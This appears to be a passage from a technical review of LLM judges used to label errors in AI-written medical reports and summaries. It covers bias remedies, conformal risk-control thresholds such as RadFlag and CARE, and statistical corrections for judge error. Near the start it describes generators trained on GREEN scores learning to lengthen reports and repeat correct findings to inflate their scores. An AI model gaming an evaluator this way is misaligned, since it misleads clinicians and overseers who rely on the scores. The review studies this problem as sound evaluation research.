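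The hospital could catch such changes by regularly running the judge on a fixed set of drafts. If the labels change, the cause must be the judge or its settings.

### Training a generator on the judge's score

Training a generator on a judge's scores can turn a small fault in the judge into a large one. *CheXalign* (2024) used GREEN to choose between chest X-ray reports and trained generators on the preferred ones, without human feedback. For all but one of the training methods, there were signs that higher GREEN scores came with longer reports. Corbière and colleagues' example of reports that grew up to 2.5 times longer comes from this project.

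Under GREEN's formula, repeating correct findings can raise a report's score. A report with three matched findings and one significant error scores 3/4, or 0.75. If the generator repeats the three correct findings and the judge counts them again, the score rises to 6/7, or 0.86, even though the report contains no new information and still has the error.

The researchers reduced the problem by choosing the training settings with a length-controlled version of GREEN, which led to much less added text. The result was less clear for one generator, CheXagent-2, whose best and worst scores came from reports of similar length.

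Other faults may be harder to notice than length. If the judge often misses removed hedges, a generator could learn to sound more certain, and its score wouldn't reveal the change. After training, someone should therefore check the reports with expert labels, or at least with a judge not used in training. A second model judge is a weaker check because it may miss the same errors as the first.

### Which remedies work?

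Researchers have tested most remedies on pairs of answers, and several help in one setting but do harm in another.

| Remedy | Measured benefit | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Show a pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts differ | Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 63.5% to 68.2% (Soumik) | GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, since one answer there is always better |
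| Reason step by step before the verdict | Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 74% to 87% (Soumik) | Panel accuracy on sentence pairs fell from 72.0% to 69.2%, and shared errors increased (Kohli) |
| Combine both of these with written criteria | Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5% (Soumik) | Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on LLMBar fell from 66.5% to 53.5% |
| Average scores from a normal and a reversed scale | Agreement with human ratings rose in 13 of 14 tests (Kim and colleagues) | The largest gain in rank correlation was 0.04, and the cost doubles |
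| Use a panel from several model families | Self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or rose (Pombal and colleagues) | Some self-preference remained |

None of the strategies Soumik tested consistently reduced length bias across all the models. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for formatting, but only from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on simple instructions.

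Training can also make a judge less biased. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on examples in which the worse answer had a misleading feature, such as extra length or a confident tone. They report that this reduced bias while largely preserving the judges' general accuracy. Ordinary judge training doesn't guarantee this, since the specialised judges in their study were often more biased than general-purpose models.

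Reference checking is more like labelling claims than like choosing between two answers, so Kohli's result is a reason to test step-by-step reasoning before adopting it. A panel of judges may reduce self-preference, but it can't correct mistakes that most of its members share, such as being too strict. A team can check whether a judge misses changes in certainty with a test like Chen and colleagues'. It could take drafts that agree with their references, remove words such as "possible" from some findings, and count how many of these changes the judge labels as errors.

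## What happens to a safety threshold set with the judge's labels?

Some systems use a judge's labels to decide which sentences a clinician should check. They score each sentence, for example by how well the source supports it, and flag those with low scores. *Conformal risk control* chooses the cut-off score from labelled examples and mathematically guarantees a limit on the rate of a chosen kind of mistake. The guarantee covers mistakes as measured by those labels, even if the labels are wrong. If a judge misses half of the errors, a threshold set with its labels can let through far more errors than the target allows.

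### How conformal risk control chooses a threshold

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Suppose a hospital wants to flag doubtful sentences in AI-written summaries. It has 99 summaries with labelled errors (the calibration set) and a support score between 0 and 1 for every sentence. The system flags each sentence that scores at or below a threshold λ.

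The hospital first defines a *loss*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly a threshold does on one summary. Here the loss is 1 if at least one error in the summary goes unflagged, and 0 otherwise. The hospital also sets a risk target α of 5%. The rule then picks the lowest threshold that meets the target with a small margin:

$$\frac{\ell_1(\lambda) + \dots + \ell_n(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

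where $n$ is the number of calibration documents and $\ell_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on document $i$. With 99 summaries, the left-hand side is the number of summaries with an unflagged error, plus one, divided by 100. The numbers below are invented.

| Threshold | Sentences flagged | Summaries with an unflagged error | Left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 14 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 8 | 9% |
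| 0.6 | 11% | 4 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 19% | 1 | 2% |

The rule picks 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 would also meet the target, but clinicians would have to check more sentences.

The extra one in the formula counts the next summary as a failure in advance. The proof relies on *exchangeability*, which means every ordering of the 99 old summaries and the new one is equally likely. Each of the 100 is then equally likely to be the new one, so the new summary's chance of failing is no higher than the failure rate among all 100, which the formula keeps at or below 5%. The other main conditions, given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), are that the loss stays between 0 and 1 and never rises as the threshold rises. The method doesn't assume anything about how good the scores are, though poor scores lead to more flags.

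*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) points out that the guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets. A hospital calibrates once, and its true risk could end up above the target. By itself, a 5% average implies only that the chance of a true risk of 10% or more is at most one half. Large calibration sets make such a high risk much less likely. Related methods guarantee the target with a stated confidence, such as 95%, but usually produce more flags.

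Suppose the labels in the example came from a judge, which found an unflagged error in 4 of the 99 summaries, and physicians would have found one in 10 of the 99. The rule would still pick 0.6, and the guarantee would still hold for the judge's labels. But physicians would find an unflagged error in about 10% of future summaries. Having the same judge label 10,000 more summaries would remove most of the sampling error, but it would not narrow the gap between the judge's labels and the physicians'.

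### RadFlag: a threshold set with GPT-4's labels

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) set such a threshold for AI-written chest X-ray reports. The generator wrote one report at a low temperature, which keeps it close to its most likely wording, and ten more varied reports at a higher temperature. GPT-4 then counted how many of the ten supported each sentence of the first report. RadFlag flags a sentence if its count is below the threshold, because it assumes that a generator repeats the findings it is confident about.

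To choose the threshold, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the sentences of 300 generated reports with the radiologists' reports. A sentence counted as factual only if the radiologist's report fully supported it, so a finding with the wrong severity counted as hallucinated. The loss was 1 for a factual sentence that RadFlag flagged, and the target was 5%. This loss grows as the threshold rises, so the threshold should be the highest one that meets the target. The paper's printed formula has one fraction upside down and selects the lowest threshold, which would flag nothing. The chosen threshold was 6 supporting reports for the generator MedVersa and 4 for RaDialog.

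Two physicians and another clinician labelled 547 sentences to check GPT-4's labels:

| | Clinicians: not supported | Clinicians: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4: not supported** | 179 | 42 | 221 |
| **GPT-4: supported** | 47 | 279 | 326 |
| **Total** | 226 | 321 | 547 |

GPT-4 agreed with the clinicians on 84% of the sentences. It flagged 79% of the sentences they judged unsupported (its sensitivity) and 13% of those they judged supported (its false alarm rate). It raised nearly as many false alarms as it missed unsupported sentences, so the overall share it labelled unsupported, 40%, was close to the clinicians' 41%.

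Zhang and colleagues then tested the threshold on 208 more MedVersa reports, again with GPT-4's labels:

| | GPT-4: hallucinated | GPT-4: factual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 147 | 54 | 201 |
| **Not flagged** | 375 | 852 | 1,227 |
| **Total** | 522 | 906 | 1,428 |

RadFlag was right about 73% of the sentences it flagged, but it left 72% of the hallucinated sentences unflagged. The 5% target didn't prevent these misses because it limits only unnecessary flags. A system that flagged nothing would have met it. RadFlag caught 54 of the 141 hallucinated sentences about tubes and other devices (38%), but only 9 of the 72 about the pleura (13%), a category that includes collapsed lungs and effusions.

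Whether RadFlag met its target depends on the denominator. The 54 wrong flags are 3.8% of all sentences but 6.0% of the factual ones. The formula controls the 3.8% figure because it averages the loss over all sentences. But Zhang and colleagues describe the target in words as a limit on the share of factual statements that RadFlag flags, and 6.0% is over that limit. For RaDialog, the two figures are 4.5% and 8.6%. The gap widens as a generator makes more errors, because factual sentences make up less of the total. Calibrating on factual sentences alone would control the share of factual sentences flagged.

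RadFlag can also flag whole reports. The 57 MedVersa reports with two or more flagged sentences averaged 4.2 hallucinated sentences. The other 151 averaged 1.9, so a reader couldn't safely skip them.

### Which way do label errors push the threshold?

Consider the claims that reach a reader without a flag, and let $r$ be the share of them that are truly errors. A judge with sensitivity $s$ and false alarm rate $f$ labels a share $s$ of those errors as errors, along with a share $f$ of the correct claims. The error rate according to the labels is therefore

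$$s\,r + f(1 - r) = f + (s - f)\,r$$

This is lower than the true rate $r$ when

$$(1 - s)\,r > f(1 - r)$$

The left side represents the errors the judge misses, and the right side represents its false alarms. The judge's labels therefore understate the risk when misses outnumber false alarms among the unflagged claims.

The table applies the formula to two judges. The lenient judge has 50% sensitivity and a 1.4% false alarm rate, which are GPT-5's rates on the visit notes when measured against the first clinician. The strict judge is invented, with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate.

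| True error rate among unflagged claims | Lenient judge's labels | Strict judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 3.8% | 14.0% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 18.0% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 26.0% |

The lenient judge overstates the risk when errors make up less than about 2.7% of the unflagged claims and understates it above that level. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the share of unflagged claims that are errors, as well as on the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate.

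Conformal risk control keeps the error rate according to the labels below α. Solving for $r$ gives the highest true rate that this allows, ignoring the small margin in the rule:

$$r \le \frac{\alpha - f}{s - f}$$

With a 15% target, the lenient judge's labels would allow a true error rate of up to 28%, while the strict judge's would allow only 6%. With a 5% target, the lenient judge's labels would allow 7.4%. The strict judge would label 10% of claims as errors even if all of them were correct, so the target would be unreachable and the system would have to flag everything. Using a strict judge's labels therefore wastes clinicians' time. Using a lenient judge's labels exposes patients to more errors than the hospital agreed to.

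RadFlag limits unnecessary flags rather than missed errors, but a lenient judge is still harmful. When RadFlag correctly flags an error that the judge overlooked, the flag counts as unnecessary. The rule then lowers the threshold, so RadFlag flags fewer errors.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. GPT-4 labelled 73% of RadFlag's 201 flagged MedVersa sentences as hallucinated. If its sensitivity on these sentences was 79% and its false alarm rate was 13%, as in the clinicians' check, about 91% of them were truly hallucinated. About 18 flags would be wrong, rather than the 54 implied by GPT-4's labels, and RadFlag could have flagged more sentences and still met its target.

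This calculation assumes that the judge's labelling mistakes are unrelated to the scores. That is doubtful for RadFlag, since GPT-4 produced both the labels and the scores. If GPT-4 misinterprets a correct sentence, it may find no support for it in either the ten extra reports or the radiologist's report. The sentence then gets a low score and an error label, so the wrong flag is counted as correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such shared mistakes could have inflated their results.

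Shared mistakes are more dangerous when the aim is to limit missed errors. The scoring model rated the unflagged errors as well supported, and the judge may do the same. Suppose the lenient judge finds half of all errors but only a fifth of the unflagged ones. A true error rate of 10% would then appear as 3.3% instead of 6.3%.

### Random mistakes make a threshold more cautious

Several research groups have tested this by deliberately corrupting calibration labels. In Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, the task is to decide when to trust a judge that picks the better of two answers. SCOPE accepts a verdict only if the judge is sufficiently sure of it, and aims for at most 10% errors among the accepted verdicts. The researchers flipped a random share of the human preferences in the calibration set, recalculated the threshold and tested it against unflipped preferences. Two of their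 twelve combinations of judge and test set show the pattern:

| Labels flipped | Llama 3.1 70B on MT-Bench: errors | Verdicts accepted | Qwen2.5 32B on RewardBench: errors | Verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 55% | 9.8% | 98% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 15% | 5.5% | 82% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 2% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0% |

The formula predicts these results well. Flipping 5% of labels at random is like using a judge with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate. The highest true error rate that a 10% target allows is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or 5.6%. In the twelve combinations, the measured rate was between 4.6% and 5.6%. With 10% of labels flipped, false alarms alone reach the 10% target, so SCOPE accepts almost nothing.

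Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, found the same with models that describe images. Their system prompts the model to judge whether each claim in its own description is true, and deletes the claims that get a low probability of "yes". Flipping 15% of the calibration labels lowered the error rate among the remaining claims from 5.4% to below 0.1%, but raised the share of descriptions with no claims left from 25% to 77%. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of labels reduced violations of the risk target from 11% to zero, but cut the share of questions answered from 85% to 8.5%.

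That last study calls this a "highly desirable property". It is reassuring about typing mistakes or careless annotators, but much less so about a lenient judge. Most of the claims that a system lets through are correct, so random flips mainly mark correct claims as errors, as a strict judge would. A lenient judge rarely does this, but often marks false claims as correct. Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that systematic bias in the labels could make the threshold too permissive.

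### Missed errors make it less safe

CARE, the system for which Bedi and colleagues collected GPT-5's labels, was tested with this kind of mistake. Llama 3.3 70B writes a medical summary, and the smaller model GPT-5-mini rates each sentence five times as supported, partly supported or unsupported. CARE averages the ratings and flags sentences with low averages. It uses the same loss as the hospital example, where a summary fails if it contains at least one unflagged error, and the target failure rate is 15%.

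With GPT-5's labels unchanged, 5.7% to 12.8% of new summaries failed, depending on the type of document, and CARE flagged 8% to 24% of sentences. Without calibration, existing error detectors exceeded the 15% target at their default cut-off in five of seven tests. Calibration can bring a weak detector within the target, but sometimes only by making it flag too much to be useful. With the small model Qwen3.5 4B as the scorer, CARE had to flag every sentence in the visit notes and hospital summaries.

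Bedi and colleagues then removed some of the error labels from the calibration set, recalculated the threshold and tested it against GPT-5's original labels. The table shows the share of summaries that failed, averaged over 100 random splits of the documents.

| Error labels removed | Visit notes | Hospital stays | Chest X-rays | Discharge summaries | Biomedical articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
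| None | 12.2% | 12.5% | 5.7% | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| 10%, at random | 13.0% | 14.0% | 5.7% | 14.2% | 7.8% |
| 20%, at random | 14.7% | 15.8% | 5.9% | 15.9% | 12.4% |
| 50%, at random | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25.8% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Mainly errors that the scorer rated as supported | 17.3% | 16.2% | 11.8% | 27.1% | 6.6% |

Removing 20% of the error labels raised two of the five failure rates slightly above the target. Removing half raised all five above it, to between 17% and 26%. The formula for single claims would allow up to 30% (0.15/0.5). The actual rates were lower because many summaries with errors contain more than one, and a summary still counts as a failure in calibration if one unflagged error keeps its label. Extra false alarms among the labels could only have made CARE more cautious.

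The last row of the table tests the more dangerous case, in which the judge and the scorer overlook the same errors. In that case, the failure rate reached 27% for the discharge summaries. Such overlap could easily occur in practice, since GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini are related models. GPT-5 missed 19 of the errors that clinicians had marked in the visit notes, and GPT-5-mini gave 7 of those 19 a perfect support score, so no threshold can catch those 7 without flagging every sentence.

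These failure rates also leave out the errors that GPT-5 missed in its original labels. At least for the visit notes, even the uncorrupted row therefore comes from a lenient judge. The experiment shows the effect of further misses, but only clinicians' labels can show how often the summaries actually failed.

### CARE's thresholds under clinicians' labels

Bedi and colleagues therefore applied the thresholds set with GPT-5's labels to the 46 summaries that two clinicians had labelled. Using each labeller's labels in turn, they counted the summaries with at least one unflagged error.

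| | GPT-5's labels | First clinician's | Second clinician's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Hospital stays | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Chest X-rays | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All | 3 of 46 (7%) | 5 of 46 (11%) | 4 of 46 (9%) |

Overall, the thresholds stayed within the 15% target under both clinicians' labels, but in the visit notes the failure rates were 20% and 27%. Fifteen notes are too few to tell whether the true rate exceeds the target, since 4 failures in 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 52%. But the visit notes are also where GPT-5 was clearly more lenient than the clinicians, so a true rate above the target would not be surprising.

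GPT-5 found only about half of the 83 errors that the clinicians labelled, but the thresholds set with its labels caught 73 of them. This was partly because GPT-5-mini, which scored the sentences, often gave low scores to sentences that GPT-5 had not labelled as errors. The thresholds also flagged about 14% of the sentences in the visit notes, while GPT-5 had labelled only 4.4% as errors, so they could catch borderline sentences that GPT-5 and the clinicians judged differently. A system would be less likely to catch errors the judge missed if its threshold flagged fewer sentences or its scorer made the same mistakes as the judge.

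Most of the 46 summaries had also been in the calibration set. Bedi and colleagues argue that this mainly makes the figures for GPT-5's labels look better, since the clinicians' labels were not used to choose the threshold. The sample also has no discharge summaries, the documents worst affected in the experiment with shared mistakes.

CARE also highlights important sentences in the source that the summary seems to have left out. Its target for this task is to leave no more than 15% of a document's true omissions unhighlighted, on average. In the visit notes, the figure was 3.3% using GPT-5's labels, 6.7% using the first clinician's and 21.0% using the second's. The same threshold met the target with one clinician's labels but not the other's because they disagreed about which omissions mattered. A hospital that replaced the judge's labels with an expert's would still have to decide which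 expert to use.

A flag helps only if someone acts on it. In a small trial, three clinicians did 75 reviews of summaries, some with CARE's help and some without. With CARE, the share of omissions highlighted by either the clinician or CARE rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, but that includes CARE's highlights that the clinician didn't use. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. They corrected flagged and unflagged errors in the summaries at similar rates. The guarantee covers how often errors go unflagged, so even with perfect labels it wouldn't show how many errors remain in the final text.

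### When the documents or the generator change

Everything above assumes that new documents resemble the calibration set. For RadFlag's test set, Zhang and colleagues favoured reports with few references to earlier scans, because such references are hard to check. A threshold set on these reports is not guaranteed to hold for ordinary ones.

To test a poor match, Badshah and colleagues set SCOPE's threshold on RewardBench, where the judges made relatively few mistakes, and used it on two harder sets, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Between 15% and 20% of the accepted verdicts were wrong, against a target of 10%. When they set the threshold on the harder sets and used it on RewardBench, only 3.5% to 6.7% were wrong, but SCOPE accepted fewer verdicts than it could have. A hospital that sets its threshold on routine cases and then uses it in intensive care should expect more errors than its target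 allows.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, set a threshold on one dataset and used it to decide which language model outputs to release on another. The models extracted names from text or answered factual questions. The outputs missed the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers, and adjusting the threshold continuously as results came in also failed in 14.

One reason is that the new datasets were very hard, with error rates of 40% to 84%. Kotte points out that no threshold can rescue a generator this poor without withholding a large share of its output. Let $\mu$ be the generator's overall error rate. In the best case, everything withheld is wrong, and the released part contains errors at exactly the target rate α. The share withheld must then be at least

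$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

For an error rate of 40% and a target of 10%, the required share is a third of all outputs. The same calculation works for flags. By GPT-4's labels, 37% of MedVersa's sentences were hallucinated, so reducing the rate among unflagged sentences to 5% would require flagging at least a third of all sentences, even with perfect scores. RadFlag flagged 14%, and 31% of the rest were hallucinated. A team can calculate the required share before it builds anything, but the result will be too low if the judge is lenient.

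The threshold also needs to be recalibrated when the generator changes. When Bedi and colleagues replaced Llama 3.3 70B with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini and recalibrated, the failure rate for unflagged errors stayed between 11.1% and 14.5%. These figures again rely on GPT-5's labels, including for summaries that GPT-5 wrote. If GPT-5 labels fewer of the errors in its own text, those summaries would appear safer than they are. Without recalibration, CARE's thresholds were less reliable on other types and lengths of document. Atabuzzaman and colleagues add that even an update to the same model requires recalibration.

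The judge's error rates, like the generator's, can change at a new hospital. If the reference reports there are shorter, the judge will label more correct claims as errors, and the new threshold will be stricter even if the generator makes no more errors than before. If the notes are longer or full of local abbreviations, the judge may miss more errors, and the threshold will be too loose. Recalibrating with the judge's labels wouldn't reveal either problem, so someone would have to check a sample of the labels again at the new hospital.

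A threshold can meet its target overall and still fail badly for one group of patients. Suppose 90% of a hospital's summaries come from routine wards, where 12% have an unflagged error, and the other 10% come from intensive care, where 42% have one. The overall rate is still 15%. Calibrating each group separately avoids this, but every group then needs its own labelled documents. With fewer than 19 in a group, the rule can't meet a 5% target, even if none of them has an unflagged error.

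Kotte found one approach that avoided violations in all 16 transfers. It released outputs only while accumulating evidence showed that the error rate was under control. But it needed the right answer for every input, including those whose outputs it had withheld. In a hospital, clinicians would have to check every summary, which is the work the threshold was meant to save.

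## Can the judge's errors be corrected for, and at what cost?

A hospital that knows its judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate can use the share of sentences the judge flags to estimate the share that are actually wrong. It might learn that about 6% of sentences are wrong, but not which ones. The correction also requires expert labels, and when errors are rare, it can require more of them than having experts check the generator's text directly.

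### The classical correction

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with screening tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, pointed out that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave the adjustment. If a judge has sensitivity $s$ and false alarm rate $f$, and labels a share $q$ of all claims as errors, the true error rate is

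$$r = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

For example, GPT-5 labelled 4.4% of the visit-note sentences in Bedi and colleagues' study as errors. Measured against the first clinician's labels, its sensitivity was 50% and its false alarm rate was 1.4%. The corrected error rate is therefore (4.4% − 1.4%)/(50% − 1.4%), or 6.2%.

The corrected rate is imprecise because it depends on two uncertain estimates. The 95% interval for the sensitivity is 34% to 66%, which gives a corrected rate between 9.2% and 4.7%. The false alarm rate is based on six false alarms and could plausibly be between 0.5% and 3%. That uncertainty alone could put the corrected rate anywhere between 7.9% and 3.0%.

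The correction becomes unstable when $s$ and $f$ are close, because the formula divides by the difference between them. A one-point error in $q$ changes the result by 1.5 points when the difference is 0.66, and by 10 points when it is 0.1.

Even with a better judge, the correction is unreliable when errors are rare. In the RadFlag check, GPT-4 caught 79% of errors and wrongly flagged 13% of correct claims. If 1% of a generator's claims were wrong, GPT-4 would label about 13.7% as errors, and nearly all of those would be false alarms. The interval for its false alarm rate runs from about 10% to 17%. Correcting with the 10% rate would give an estimated error rate of about 5%, while correcting with 17% would give one below zero.

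The corrected estimate turns negative whenever the judge flags errors at a lower rate than its assumed false alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, three of the four corrected figures fell below zero, and one of the judge's two error rates rested on only three human labels. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, so no formula could recover the true rate from its output.

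The correction is more useful when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, GPT-5.4 found 87% of the similar pairs and wrongly matched 3% of the others. The paper then used these two rates to correct GPT-5.4's results on 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates were the same throughout.

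*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in $s$ and $f$. In its example, the judge rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That example is unusually favourable. The judge accepts 30% of all answers, which is also the share of wrong answers it accepts, so the estimated accuracy is zero and the interval can extend only upward. If the judge accepted half of the answers, the same formula would require nearly 900 labels for an interval that narrow.

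### A test for whether a generator meets a limit

A hospital often needs to know whether the generator's error rate is below the limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that uses a small set of human labels and a large set of judge labels.

1. Experts label a small set of claims, and the judge labels the same claims. This gives estimates of $s$ and $f$.
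2. The limit $\alpha$ is converted to the error rate that the judge would report for a generator exactly at the limit: $\alpha' = f + (s - f)\alpha$.
3. The converted limit is lowered to allow for chance, including the uncertainty in $s$ and $f$. The result is the pass mark.
4. The judge labels the large set. The generator passes if the judge's error rate is below the pass mark.

For a 5% chance of passing a generator that is exactly at the limit, the pass mark is

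$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n} + \frac{\alpha^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

where $n$ is the number of claims the judge labels, $n_1$ the number of errors in the human-labelled set and $n_0$ the number of correct claims in it. The 5% is approximate, and Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation can be poor for very small samples and rare failures.

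Suppose a hospital uses GPT-4's rates from the RadFlag check, which come from 226 errors and 321 correct claims. GPT-4 then labels 10,000 claims from a new generator, and the limit is 5%.

| | Share of claims labelled as errors |
|---|---|
| Converted limit | 16.4% |
| Allowance for uncertainty | 3.0 points |
| Pass mark | 13.4% |
| Expected for a generator that makes no errors | 13.1% |

Only a generator with a true error rate below about 0.45% would be expected to pass, although the limit is 5%. Even a perfect generator would pass only about 56% of the time if the hospital repeated the whole procedure with new human labels each time.

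Having GPT-4 label more claims would barely help, because about 95% of the variance under the square root comes from the uncertainty in $f$. With a million judged claims, the 0.45% would rise only to 0.54%. Changing the mix of human labels would help more. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, such as ten correct claims and ten errors, and then collecting more of whichever kind reduces the uncertainty most, which here is correct claims. If the same 547 labels covered 514 correct claims and 33 errors, instead of 321 and 226, a generator with an error rate of up to about 1.3% would be expected to pass.

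Human labels alone would do better still. If experts labelled 547 of the new generator's own claims and nobody used a judge, the pass mark would be about 3.5%. With large samples, the test with a judge has the better chance of passing a safe generator only if

$$(s-f)^2 > \frac{1}{r(1-r)}\left[\frac{\alpha^2 s(1-s)}{r} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{1-r}\right]$$

where $r$ is the generator's true error rate. The table applies this condition to four judges. The first two have the rates of GPT-4 in the RadFlag check and GPT-5 on the visit notes, and the other two are invented.

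| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Does the judge help if the limit is 25% and the true rate 20%? | If the limit is 5% and the true rate 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 13% | no | no |
| 50% | 1.4% | no | no |
| 90% | 5% | yes | no |
| 95% | 1% | yes | yes |

When errors are rare, then, a judge must be extremely accurate before its labels improve on the human labels needed to calibrate it. Feng and colleagues also compared their test with one given the exact values of $s$ and $f$. The test with exact values was always more powerful, so much of the lost power comes from having to estimate the two rates.

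*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce that cost by estimating the error rate together with $s$ and $f$, while keeping both within a plausible range. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all claims alike. Grouping claims by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels, but they are too small to solve the problem in the example above.

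### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, *prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), doesn't use $s$ and $f$. It takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average of the human label minus the judge's label on a small set.

Suppose the judge labels 15% of 10,000 claims as errors. On 500 other claims from the same generator, it labels 16% as errors and physicians label 4.4%. Subtracting this 11.6-point difference from 15% gives a corrected estimate of 3.4%.

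The method makes no assumption about how the judge works or how good it is, but the human-labelled claims must be a random sample of the claims in question. The judge must also be independent of those labels, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, so a team shouldn't use the same 500 claims to improve the judge's prompt.

A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise. If the judge in this example had GPT-4's rates from the RadFlag check, the 95% margin would be about ±3.1 points, compared with about ±1.6 from the 500 human labels alone.

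*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by starting from the human labels and adding the difference between the judge's averages on the two sets, multiplied by a weight chosen from the data. The best weight here is about 0.16, which gives an estimate of 4.2%. This estimate is essentially never worse than one from human labels alone, but it may not be much better. In this example, 500 human labels and 10,000 judge labels together give about the same precision as 560 human labels alone.

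Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use a random sample of the same data. They also compared the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 human choices, and they used 10% of these for calibration.

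| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |

By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points, so using the judges does not seem to have reduced the number of human labels needed here. The judges were weak at this task, and in several cases their sensitivity was only 14 points above their false alarm rate.

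As Lee and colleagues emphasise, the Rogan–Gladen correction can still work when errors are more common in the human-labelled set than in the new text, provided $s$ and $f$ stay the same. In the RadFlag check, clinicians labelled 41.3% of sentences as errors and GPT-4 labelled 40.4%, so the prediction-powered correction would add 0.9 points. If the new generator's true error rate were 5%, GPT-4 would label about 16.4% of sentences as errors. The prediction-powered estimate would then be 17.3%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would give 5%.

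### How many human labels can a judge save?

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that no unbiased correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many claims the judge labels, if the judge is no more accurate than the generator. Here the judge's accuracy is how often it matches the true labels, which must be at least half of the time, and the generator's is how often it is right.

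The proof depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's labels and the true ones. A judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a fraction $\rho^2$, which can't exceed 0.5 under these conditions. High agreement alone doesn't guarantee any reduction.

A judge that compares a draft with a reference can be more accurate than the generator, because comparing two reports is easier than reading an X-ray. Dorner and colleagues say that savings above this limit are possible in such cases. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the generator could save up to 75% of the labels, and one that makes a fifth as many could save up to 90%. But these are upper limits, and the published counts from two earlier studies imply much smaller savings. The last row uses the invented generator with 3.4% errors.

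| Judge and text | Claims that are correct | Judge's agreement with the experts | Most human labels it could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, RadFlag's radiology sentences | 59% | 84% | 44% |
| GPT-5, visit notes | 93% | 95% | 34% |
| GPT-4's rates, invented generator | 97% | 87% | 11% |

Dorner and colleagues found a similar result on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no judge labels, correcting for the judge's errors reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes or no helped a little.

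Saving a third of the labels is worthwhile when each one takes a physician minutes, but physicians still have to provide the other two-thirds.

### When the generator changes

The Rogan–Gladen correction would take much less work if a hospital could measure $s$ and $f$ once and use them for every later generator. But these values may change. A new generator may make subtler errors that the judge misses more often, or add more correct details that the reference doesn't mention. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) adds that the judge may miss more errors if the new generator comes from the judge's own model family.

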